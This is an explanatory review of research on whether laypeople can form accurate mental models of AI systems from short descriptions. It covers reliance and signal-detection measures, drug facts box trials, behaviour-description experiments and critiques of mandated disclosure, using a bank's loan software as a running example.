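# Can laypeople form accurate mental models of AI systems from short descriptions?

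## What a mental model of an AI system is and how its accuracy is measured

A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, which the person uses to predict what the system will do. People form mental models of AI systems by using them, hearing about them and reading short descriptions of them. Companies and public bodies attach these descriptions to their systems as notices, labels, warning banners and one-paragraph explanations, so that readers know what a system does, when to trust it and when to object. The descriptions take from a few seconds to a few minutes to read. Researchers in human-computer interaction and risk communication have run experiments to find out whether readers learn any of this.

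A bank's letter refusing someone a loan may mention that software helped to assess the application. From that one line, the applicant may try to work out whether the software would also have refused a neighbour with the same income, how often it is wrong, whether it was wrong this time, and whether to ask a member of staff to look again. Answering one of these questions well does not guarantee answering the next one well. The questions also matter to banks and regulators that rely on applicants to report bad decisions, because they will not hear about the ones that applicants fail to recognise.

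### Mental models and folk theories

Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, trace the idea of mental models to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. He proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that a person can anticipate events and decide what to do. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that forecast the tides although no part of it resembled the earth, the moon or the sea. Johnson-Laird first developed his own theory to explain how people understand language. He proposed that they build a model of the situation they hear or read about. If he is right, the applicant builds a model from the bank's one line and has to supply most of it from elsewhere.

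Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983) applied the idea to everyday machines. It distinguished the machine itself (the target system), the accurate and complete account of it that a designer or teacher draws up (the conceptual model), and whatever the user has in mind (the mental model). A short description gives part of a conceptual model, and its author hopes the reader will adopt that part into their mental model. Norman's observations give some reason to doubt that this happens reliably. Experienced users of pocket calculators pressed the clear key several times before each problem, even on calculators that did not need clearing, because the habit saved them from remembering which ones did. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people mix up similar devices, and that they have little ability to "run" a model in their heads. An applicant who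 reads a bank's notice about its software once may forget it or confuse it with what they know about another bank's software.

A mental model can be useful without being technically correct. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, point out that nobody needs to understand the refrigeration cycle to have a working model of a refrigerator's controls. But the model does have to let people predict what the system will do if they change something. Wrong predictions can be harmful. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *MM/AI: Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a user who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in a .gitignore (a list of files for version-control software to skip), and so may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

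Researchers often divide mental models into functional and structural ones. A functional model is knowledge of how to use a system, and a structural model adds knowledge of how the system works inside. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, used two short videos to induce the two kinds. One explained how to use an AI writing assistant, and the other also explained how it worked. Their 48 participants then wrote cover letters with the assistant, which the researchers had set up to offer some ungrammatical suggestions. The group that watched the structural video understood the system better, but its letters contained more grammatical errors. The experiment was small, but it is early evidence that understanding a system should be treated separately from catching its mistakes. Definitions of the two kinds vary somewhat. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental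 Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies and define functional models by how a system behaves, which is broader than how to use it. They also found that some studies go beyond both categories to look at analogies, or at people's tendency to think of an AI system as a kind of person.

When a system is too opaque for people to form a structured picture of it, they tend to fall back on folk theories. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) cites French and Hancock's definition of a folk theory, which is roughly an intuitive causal explanation of a system that guides what a person thinks and does when dealing with it. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) reviews research on Spotify users, among whom one common folk theory treats the recommendation algorithm as a social being that watches its listeners, and another treats it as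 a machine that listeners can train. Folk theories can also cover the motives of whoever built the system. A refused applicant who thinks "the bank uses this to keep out people from my part of town" has a folk theory that may be true.

### Who reads the description, and what is in it

The loan officer who sees the software's score is its user, and the applicant is the decision subject, the person the system decides about. The officer sees hundreds of outputs, can compare them, and may have the authority to overrule them. The applicant sees one output, usually has nothing to compare it to, and can only accept it or complain. Laypeople can be in either position, since anyone who asks a chatbot a question is a user. But results from experiments on users don't necessarily apply to decision subjects, and all the experiments on reliance described below gave participants the officer's role.

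Short descriptions also differ in content. For the loan software, a bank could write any of these:

- an accuracy figure ("correct in 80% of cases");
- a statement of where the system fails ("less reliable for people who are self-employed");
- an account of how it works ("compares your application with those of past borrowers");
- a general warning ("this system can make mistakes");
- the reasons for one decision ("refused because your existing debts are too high for your income").

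The accuracy figure and the general warning apply equally to every output, so neither helps a reader pick out the wrong ones. A statement of where the system fails can help, because a self-employed applicant can recognise their own case in it. Reasons for a single decision give the applicant a fact to check, in this example the amount of debt. An account of how the system works leaves readers to infer for themselves where it fails, which is hard if Norman was right that people run their mental models poorly.

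### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Researchers have not agreed on how to elicit a mental model. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues list interviews, thinking aloud, free drawing, card sorting, comprehension scales and prediction tests, and they note that each method assumes something different about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. For judging short descriptions, it helps to look at what people can do with their mental models rather than at the models themselves. Four outcomes matter, and studies often measure one as a proxy for another.

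The most direct test of a mental model is forward simulation, in which people predict the system's output on cases they have not seen. Popowski and colleagues, for instance, asked people which of two new posts a social media algorithm would rank higher, a task on which random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On some tasks the baseline should be higher than guessing, because people can score well without knowing anything about the system. If a system is right 80% of the time on questions that people can easily answer themselves, someone who always predicts the correct answer will score 80%. Only the cases in which the system errs would show whether that person had learned anything about the system.

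Calibration is how closely people's estimates of a system's reliability match its actual reliability. A researcher can ask people how many of the system's next 100 answers will be right and compare their estimates with the true number. If the system gets 80 right, someone who guessed 95 trusts it too much, and someone who guessed 60 trusts it too little. Trust questionnaires don't allow this comparison. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, for example, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to rate their agreement with statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale, where no rating is the correct one. If the average falls after a warning, people trust the system less, but researchers cannot tell from the ratings whether this new opinion is closer to the truth. Even a well-calibrated person may know that 20 answers in 100 are wrong without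 knowing which ones.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, as Schemmer and colleagues stress, and the two can come apart: people sometimes follow an adviser they distrust, or turn down one piece of advice from an adviser they generally trust. To measure reliance, the researchers have each participant answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. The first answer is essential. Without it, nobody can tell whether a participant who ends up agreeing with the AI followed the advice or held that view all along. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases in which the first answer and the advice already agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

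- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was at first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was at first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

A person who always switches scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and a person who never switches scores the reverse, so either ratio alone can mislead. For example, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that participants whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than participants who saw only which features had counted, but lower relative self-reliance than participants who saw no explanation.

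Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI classifier was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that its advice was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw only the advice, while others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it most. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% in the group with highlighting and 29.6% in the group without it. Relative self-reliance was 69.5% with highlighting and 71.9% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Average trust was almost the same in the two groups.

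None of this fits refused applicants, who have no answer of their own to switch from. A decision subject can instead contest the decision, which means challenging it and asking for someone to review or reverse it. Researchers can ask people in an experiment whether they would appeal, or count real appeals. The count alone is hard to interpret. Suppose that a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and that 50 people appeal. If 5 of the 50 were wrongly refused, that group appealed at the same 5% rate as everyone else, and the appeals were unrelated to the errors. If 40 of the 50 were wrongly refused, people were recognising bad decisions quite well. To tell these situations apart, someone has to establish which of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, including the ones that nobody contested.

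### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

Comparing how people treat right and wrong outputs is the core of signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the theory as a framework for studying people who look for errors in AI outputs. The theory separates discrimination from response bias, while a simple count of caught errors combines them. Discrimination, which the paper calls sensitivity, is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Response bias is a person's readiness to accept or reject outputs, whatever their quality.

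One way to picture this is that each output seems more or less sound to a person. Right outputs seem sounder on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, and the person accepts every output above some threshold of soundness. Discrimination is the distance between the two groups' averages, and response bias is the position of the threshold. A person who raises the threshold rejects more wrong outputs but also more right ones.

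The formulas need only two proportions. In the version that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use, the hit rate H is the share of right outputs that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate F is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts. Then

d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). A d' of zero means that the person accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting, a positive c that they lean towards rejecting. Langer and colleagues treat the error, and not the correct output, as the signal to detect; turning the problem round in this way leaves d' unchanged and only reverses the sign of c.

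Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Before reading a warning, a person accepts 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. After reading it, the person accepts 80% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 64 |
| Right answers rejected | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 | about 11 |
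| Wrong answers rejected (errors caught) | 6 | about 9 |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.90 | −0.46 |

Researchers who counted only errors caught would conclude that this warning worked, since the number rises by more than half. But the person also rejects twice as many right answers as before, and d' has hardly changed, so the person has become more cautious without becoming better informed. If the person had caught the same nine errors while still rejecting only eight right answers, d' would have risen to about 1.2, a sign that they had learned something about where the system goes wrong.

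Caution can still be useful. If half of the 100 answers were wrong, the same shift in acceptance rates would lead readers to catch eight or nine more errors and reject five more right answers. In some settings, a missed error also does far more harm than an unnecessary second look. Whether suspicion protects readers depends on how often the system errs and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and readers may know neither.

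Studies suggest that people are often poor at discriminating between right and wrong advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' group without highlighting, participants switched to wrong advice in 28% of cases and to right advice in 30%, and the group averages give a d' of about 0.04. They mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI advised. This casts doubt on the researchers' view that participants could recognise wrong advice because they kept their own correct answer against it 72% of the time. With highlighting, the switching rates were 31% and 39%, for a d' of roughly 0.2. Berger and colleagues found somewhat better discrimination when they analysed over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong, which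 gives a d' of about 0.4. Explanations from the AI did not consistently improve discrimination.

People's overall scores can improve even if they get no better at spotting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the analysis gave no evidence that they helped people distinguish correct from incorrect advice. If a system is usually right, people can improve their scores just by accepting more of its advice. Scores can also stay the same when the way people make judgments changes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations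 reported a theme on weaker evidence. The experiment tested whether people could detect themes, not AI errors, so it shows a shift in how they weigh evidence more than a failure to check the AI.

A short description can improve discrimination only if it gives the reader something to look for. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues that point to a problem, and considers whether the person in charge can notice the relevant ones. Telling readers that a system is "less reliable for people who are self-employed" gives them such a cue, unlike telling them only that it "can make mistakes."

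All of these measures require someone to know which outputs are wrong. This is easy enough for a fake hotel review but harder for an unfair decision because, as Langer and colleagues point out, anyone who wants to detect unfairness must first choose a standard for it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses their example, in which ten women and ten men apply for a job and an AI system selects three of the women and four of the men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which may breach a minimum that the system's provider has set, but the person overseeing the system, who has all twenty results, still has to decide whether a difference of one interview is unfair. The seven rejected women would find this harder to judge, because each knows only her own result and cannot compare it with the others.

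## The view that short descriptions work if they say where the system fails

Optimists about short descriptions think that laypeople can understand a technical system well enough to make decisions about it, and that most descriptions fail because their writers chose the wrong facts. For an AI system, the right facts would usually include the kinds of case it gets wrong. Optimists generalise from cases like that of the self-employed applicant, who can tell that a warning about self-employed people applies to them. Most of the evidence for their view comes from work on health and environmental risks, where researchers have tested texts on the public since the early 1990s. A few experiments have applied the same idea to AI.

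### Writing to the gaps in what people know

In *Risk Communication* (2002), Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues set out a method for writing such texts, which they call the mental models approach. They observed that most public warnings rested on intuition and conventional wisdom. That was good enough for simple messages such as "don't smoke in bed", but not for the risks of complex new technologies. The chapter *Our Mental Models Approach* starts from the rule that a text should concentrate on what people need to know and do not know yet. To find out what that is, researchers go through five steps:

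1. They draw an expert model of the risk. This usually takes the form of an influence diagram, a chart in which arrows connect the factors that affect the outcome of a decision.
2. They interview laypeople with open-ended questions, so that people describe the risk in their own words.
3. They send a questionnaire to a larger group to find out how common the beliefs from the interviews are.
4. They compare those beliefs with the expert model and write a text about the gaps and errors that matter for readers' decisions.
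5. They test the draft, for instance by asking readers to say whatever comes to mind as they read, and then revise it.

The interviews often reveal beliefs that the experts did not expect. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, give the example of radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in homes. People thought it was a long-lasting contaminant, like the toxic materials at a waste site, but householders can readily fix the problem. A leaflet that covered only the health risks would not have corrected that belief, which gave people a reason to do nothing. Sometimes the experts' model is incomplete. Food safety specialists in Kenya wanted farmers to dip poultry carcasses in disinfectant, but did not know that consumers avoided disinfected meat because they feared the chemicals.

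Using this method, the bank would interview refused applicants before writing anything. If it found that most of them already knew that software makes mistakes but wrongly believed that a member of staff had checked the result, it could drop the general warning and use its one sentence to correct that belief.

The review *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, based on a literature search in February 2014, found over 100 papers that applied the method but only 12 in which researchers wrote a text and evaluated it. All 12 reported some benefit, mostly in readers' knowledge of the subject, but only five reported assigning people to the different texts at random. The researchers often wrote both the text and the questions that tested it, which biases the comparison in the text's favour. Not all the texts were short, as they ranged from one page to more than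 50.

Only one of the 12 studies, by Downs and colleagues, gave a comparison group the same content in another form. Young women who watched a video about sexually transmitted diseases learned no more than women who got the information from a book or a brochure. Yet clinical tests showed that women in the comparison groups were twice as likely to have caught a disease as those who watched the video. A knowledge test alone would not have measured the video's main benefit.

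### Drug facts boxes

Trials of the drug facts box support the optimists more firmly. The box is a one-page table that shows what percentage of people had each outcome with the drug and without it. In *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) say they designed it because American drug advertisements list side effects at length but seldom give figures for how well the drug works, and the figures that do appear can mislead. Only 13% of advertisements in a sample from popular magazines gave such figures. The cholesterol drug Lipitor was advertised as cutting the risk of stroke by nearly half, which meant a fall from 2.8% to 1.5% over four years. The box for Abilify, which some patients take in addition to an antidepressant, shows that 11 more patients in every 100 responded than on a placebo and 21 more developed severe restlessness.

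Schwartz and Woloshin first checked whether people could read the tables. Of 203 people who saw only the part about benefits, 97% read the percentages correctly. Another 274 people saw a full table for the cancer drug tamoxifen, with nine rows and two columns of data, and answered four out of five questions correctly on average.

With their colleague Gilbert Welch, they then published two randomised trials in 2009. In the first, 231 adults read advertisements for two heartburn drugs with invented names and real data, one of which worked clearly better. The researchers added facts boxes for 109 of them and gave the other 122 the standard summary of risks. In the group with boxes, 68% said they would take the better drug, compared with 31% of the others. Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, reports that 70% of the first group and 8% of the second recognised it as "a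 lot more effective". About 80% of the first group and 38% of the second saw that the two drugs had similar side effects, according to HealthDay News (2009). The second trial, which had 219 adults according to The Doctor Will See You Now, used two drugs for preventing heart disease. In this trial, 72% of the people with boxes correctly judged how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of the people without. Of those without boxes, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

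These differences are very large, partly because the comparison groups were given no figures on benefit and had to guess. Schwartz and Woloshin also declared a financial interest as founders and shareholders of a company called Informulary. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, ran a stricter test. They gave 2,305 UK residents facts about either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccines for older people, and presented the same facts as either a table or prose. Participants then answered 12 questions with the information still on the screen. People given the table got 79.6% right, and people given prose got 69.7%. The table seemed to help people at every level of education. It did not change how many would recommend the treatment to a relative, and the two groups felt about equally well informed despite the difference in their scores.

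A gain of ten percentage points is much smaller than the gains in the 2009 trials, but the result for prose also supports the view that short descriptions work. Members of the public who read a few paragraphs of statistics could answer most questions about them. But six weeks later, when 1,666 of the participants answered the same questions from memory, those who had seen the table got 29.8% right and those who had seen the prose got 27.7%. Almost nobody could recall an exact number. When the researchers showed them the information again, their scores went back up to 77.5% and 65.4%. People can use a short text well while it is in front of them, but they may remember little of a notice they read once, weeks before they need it.

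Drug facts boxes also help people make an easier decision than the one most AI users face. A patient chooses between two drugs by comparing their average results. Someone who already uses an AI system has to judge each output, so they need to know how the system performs on that kind of case.

### Telling people where an AI system fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short descriptions of where an AI system fails, which they call behaviour descriptions. One of their examples is that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails as spam 53% of the time. They recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave each person 30 cases to classify in one of three tasks. In every task, the AI performed badly on two kinds of case.

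| Task | Possible answers | Cases on which the AI got 2 of 5 right | Cases on which the AI got 1 of 5 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Genuine or fake | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Ten types of scene | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Bird photographs | Ten species | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

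On the other 20 cases the AI made one mistake. The researchers scripted its answers so that everyone saw the same number of errors. A third of the participants worked without the AI. Another third saw its answers and read beforehand that it was 90% accurate. The rest got all of this plus a behaviour description next to each of the ten cases from the two groups where the AI was weak, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

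Both groups of participants with the AI were told it was 90% accurate, but it got only 22 of the 30 cases right, or 73%. Its accuracy was lower because a task with two kinds of cases where the AI was weak and a true accuracy of 90% would have taken too long. Since both groups received the same false figure, it does not explain any difference between them. However, participants with descriptions received an accurate description alongside the false accuracy figure.

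People with descriptions did better than people without any AI in two of the three tasks. The 95% confidence interval for their advantage ran from 6 to 22 percentage points in the review task and from 0 to 16 in the bird task. In the satellite task, the three groups did not differ significantly. People got about 90% right on their own, so an AI that was right 73% of the time could do little to improve their accuracy.

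Comparing people who had the AI and the descriptions with people who had only the AI isolates the effect of the descriptions. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between these two groups in any of the tasks. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points, and the result doesn't show that the descriptions were useless. Still, most of the advantage over working alone could have come from the AI's answers.

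The descriptions helped most clearly on five woodpecker pictures. People without the AI could tell the two species apart fairly well. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse, apparently because they trusted the AI over their own judgment. People who also saw the descriptions did as well as those without the AI. The descriptions therefore protected people from bad advice on a task they could already do fairly well. On the two kinds of wren, the descriptions made no significant difference.

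Cabrera and colleagues see a second benefit. In all three tasks, people with descriptions seemed to follow the AI more often on the 20 cases that no description covered, where it was nearly always right. The researchers suggest that an AI appears more dependable when people know its errors fall into a few groups. This is plausible, but the significant differences on those 20 cases were again between people with the AI and people without it.

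Participants who saw the descriptions and those who did not gave similar ratings of how helpful the AI was, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it again. Measuring trust alone would therefore have missed the descriptions' effect on the woodpecker results.

The text appeared beside the cases it applied to, so participants did not have to notice that a review had four exclamation marks or remember that this was a bad sign. The experiment therefore tests a cue at the moment of decision more than a mental model that people retain. With a notice at the start of the task, participants would have had to do both, and given Brick and colleagues' results on recall, it would be rash to expect the same benefit. But a company that knows where its system fails can often put the warning next to the output, and for users, at least, a cue may be the better design.

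### From a true statement to a right answer

The review task shows how much the descriptions could have achieved. It had only two possible answers, so whenever the AI was wrong, the opposite answer was right. If the AI is 20% accurate on reviews with many exclamation marks, a person who always picks the opposite of its answer on those reviews will be 80% accurate. The table compares four ways of using the AI.

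| Strategy | 20 other reviews | 5 short reviews | 5 with exclamation marks | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 19 | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| Follow it on the 20, toss a coin on the rest | 19 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 24 |
| Reverse it only on reviews with exclamation marks | 19 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| Reverse it on both weak groups | 19 | 3 | 4 | 26 |

The descriptions contained enough information for people to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on both weak groups would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without reading a single review. This person would have accepted 19 of the AI's 22 right answers and only one of its eight wrong ones, which gives a signal-detection sensitivity (d') of about 2.2. In the studies of advice where people had no such cues, d' was between 0 and 0.4.

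The participants made little use of it. On average they got about 21 of 30 right, fewer than the 22 they would have got by always following the AI. The 21 is an estimate. People without the AI scored 56%, and adding the midpoint of the confidence interval for the improvement gives around 70%. On the two groups where the AI was weak, participants with descriptions did not do significantly better than people without descriptions or people without the AI.

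They must also have lost points on the other 20 reviews. Overruling the AI on the weak groups would usually have helped, so a score below 22 suggests that people often overruled it where it was right. The descriptions could have discouraged this, since the AI had no known weakness on reviews without a description, but participants had to work that out for themselves.

Cabrera and colleagues think that the descriptions in the review task were not "actionable" enough. People knew that the AI was probably wrong, but not whether they should overrule it. To use the description "20% accurate", participants had to infer that the opposite answer was 80% likely to be right, and then trust that inference over their own impression of the review. Nobody had told them that their own impressions were only 56% accurate. The woodpecker descriptions were easier to use. A description stating that the AI confuses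 two species also suggests the likely alternative, which participants could check against the picture.

If this explanation is right, a different description might have worked better: "For reviews like this one, the opposite of the AI's answer is right four times out of five." Cabrera and colleagues suggest that future experiments could test descriptions that propose an alternative answer. Some evidence suggests that people can learn to draw the inference themselves. In the review task, people with descriptions started out no more accurate than people with only the AI, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points per case, or roughly 18 points over the whole task. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

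Schwartz and Woloshin found a similar problem with drugs. A reader can understand that a drug lowers cholesterol without realising that it might not prevent heart attacks. In a national trial with 2,944 people, they added brief explanations of what such results do and do not establish. The share of people who chose a drug with proven effects on heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol rose from 59% to 71%. Another explanation, about the uncertain safety of new drugs, raised the share who preferred an older and equally effective drug from 34% to 53%. Explaining what a fact meant for the decision helped many people, though nearly half still chose the newer drug.

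The calculation for the review task also suggests an objection to behaviour descriptions. If a company knows that its system is right only 20% of the time on a recognisable group of cases, and there are only two possible answers, it can reverse those answers itself instead of leaving users to correct them. Cabrera and colleagues reply that developers often can't repair the failures they find, because fixing one can cause others and new training data are expensive. This reply is convincing for systems with many possible answers, such as one that describes photographs in words, but weaker for the review task, where the repair would need no new training. Descriptions are most useful when the developer knows that an answer is doubtful and the user is better able to find the right one, as with the woodpeckers.

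### Choosing between AI systems

Sometimes people can switch to a different AI system instead of correcting the one they have, and then a description works much like a drug facts box. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, studied this choice with 330 people. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers set the number of bad systems at three, six or nine, and replaced all ten systems after each decision so that nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

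Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others could also see an accuracy score for each. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, to imitate products that do well on published tests but badly in practice. A low score therefore always identified a bad system.

The scores did not significantly change how often people used an AI, but they greatly improved people's choice of system. The table shows the percentage of delegated decisions that went to a bad system. Its last column shows what that percentage would be if someone avoided every system with a low score and picked at random from the rest.

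| Bad systems among the ten | Names only | With accuracy scores | Random pick among high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75% |

With three or six bad systems, the scores helped people get about one more correct answer in every ten decisions. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people get worse at using the scores as the number of bad systems grows, perhaps because using them takes more mental effort. The last column suggests that the scores themselves explain most of the decline. When nine systems are bad, they include three of the four with high scores, and even a perfectly attentive reader cannot tell which three. With six bad systems, people did about as well as the scores allowed.

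This fits the explanation of the review task. People who see a low score only have to choose something else, which takes one click. They do not have to work out the right answer or trust their own judgement of a skin lesion. They also don't need an accurate picture of the market. Participants who saw only names misjudged how many of the systems were bad and did not improve much with experience, so the scores provided something that experience had not.

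Another 30 people faced nine bad systems but saw both the accuracy score and a rating of the data behind each system, which together identified the good one for certain. Only 7.7% of their delegated decisions went to a bad system, so they had understood which system was good. But they delegated just 57.7% of their decisions, even though the good system was right 90% of the time and the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. This reluctance cost them around 20% of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues mention overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

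The results come only from people who had completed a tutorial explaining what accuracy and data quality meant and had answered all the questions about it correctly. Shoppers who glance at a label would not have had this training.

Several proposed labels would bring this kind of information to real AI products. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) presents a short card on the risks and benefits of a use of AI, and describes two earlier designs. AI Nutrition Facts imitates the label on packaged food and covers the type of model, how a service uses and keeps data, and whether humans oversee it. The Open Ethics Label borrows from energy labels and covers the origin of the data, the algorithms and their types of reasoning. Few trials measure whether the public understands such labels, and the drug trials cannot replace them. The facts box helped people because it gave them results. The one for aducanumab,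 which the review *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces, states that the drug's two main trials together showed no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning. The equivalent for the loan software would be the percentage of self-employed applicants it had wrongly refused, next to the percentage for everyone else.

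## The view that short descriptions go unread or create false confidence

Sceptics point out that a description only helps if people read it, understand it and act on it, without becoming more confident than they should be. Suppose the bank sends its notice to 1,000 refused applicants. If half of them read it, half of the readers understand it, and half of those act on it, the notice helps 125 people. If the bank rewrites it so well that every reader understands it, it helps 250. The optimists' experiments mostly test this kind of rewriting, on people who have agreed to take part in a study, so a sceptic can accept the results and still expect little from a real notice.

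### The case against mandated disclosure

Two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, have made this argument about mandated disclosure, or rules that require businesses and professionals to give people information. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they reviewed such rules in lending, consumer sales, medical consent, contracts and constitutional rights, and concluded that the rules fail to inform people or improve their decisions. They blame the politics behind the rules, the incentives of the businesses that carry them out and, above all, the difficulty of using the information. They also argue that the rules often harm the people they are meant to serve. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of the pair's book, says that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failed Reign of Mandated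 Disclosure* (2015), they advise policymakers to work out which problems need regulation and what kind would help.

The point about incentives also applies to short notices. If the law only requires the bank to say that software helped assess an application, the bank can comply with one true but useless sentence.

*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replies that the two professors ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. Trials of drug facts boxes partly support this reply, since they show that a well-chosen page of figures can change people's decisions, at least when they look at it. Another critic in The Regulatory Review agrees that disclosure fails but calls it a symptom of weak regulation, which lets firms use disclosure to take advantage of consumers. On this view, the refused applicant mainly needs rules about how the bank may treat them, which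 a clearer notice can't replace.

### Notices that nobody reads

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a social network the researchers had invented. People could accept the privacy policy without opening it by clicking a "quick join" button, and 74% did. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that takes about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which take 15 to 17 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Under these terms, NameDrop would share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and users would hand over their first-born child as payment. Of the participants, 93% agreed to the terms and 98% missed these clauses. Since 7% refused the terms but only 2% noticed the clauses, most of those who refused must have had another reason.

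An optimist would say that this finding is about long documents. The reading speeds that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch assumed imply that the terms were about 4,200 words long and that 51 seconds is enough to read about 225. Most one-paragraph descriptions are shorter than that, so participants spent about as long on the terms as they would need to read a short notice. The researchers partly agree. They later repeated the experiment with older adults, 83.4% of whom accepted terms requiring them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'*, which reports that experiment, recommends that companies address long, complicated policies and quick-join buttons.

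People who pressed "quick join" never saw how long the privacy policy was, so they would have skipped even a two-line notice behind the same button. Where a notice appears may therefore matter as much as its length. Cabrera and colleagues tested behaviour descriptions that appeared next to the cases they applied to, with nothing to click. The reader's purpose probably matters too. People joining a social network want to get past the text, and the participants described policies as a nuisance. An applicant who has just been refused a loan has a reason to read the letter, although the NameDrop experiments did not measure how many would.

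### Feeling that one understands

Reading a description may leave people with little more than a feeling that they understand the system. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied this feeling in 2002, using everyday objects, and named it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants first rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

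One proposed cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. The bank's line that its software "compares your application with those of past borrowers" could have this effect, because it describes only one step, which an applicant could easily mistake for an explanation of the decision.

The fall in ratings may not all be due to an illusion, though. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a question about operating a device or about its mechanism. Someone who rates their understanding of zippers highly may mean that they can use one. If they later realise that the question was about the mechanism, their rating will fall even if they were never wrong about what they knew.

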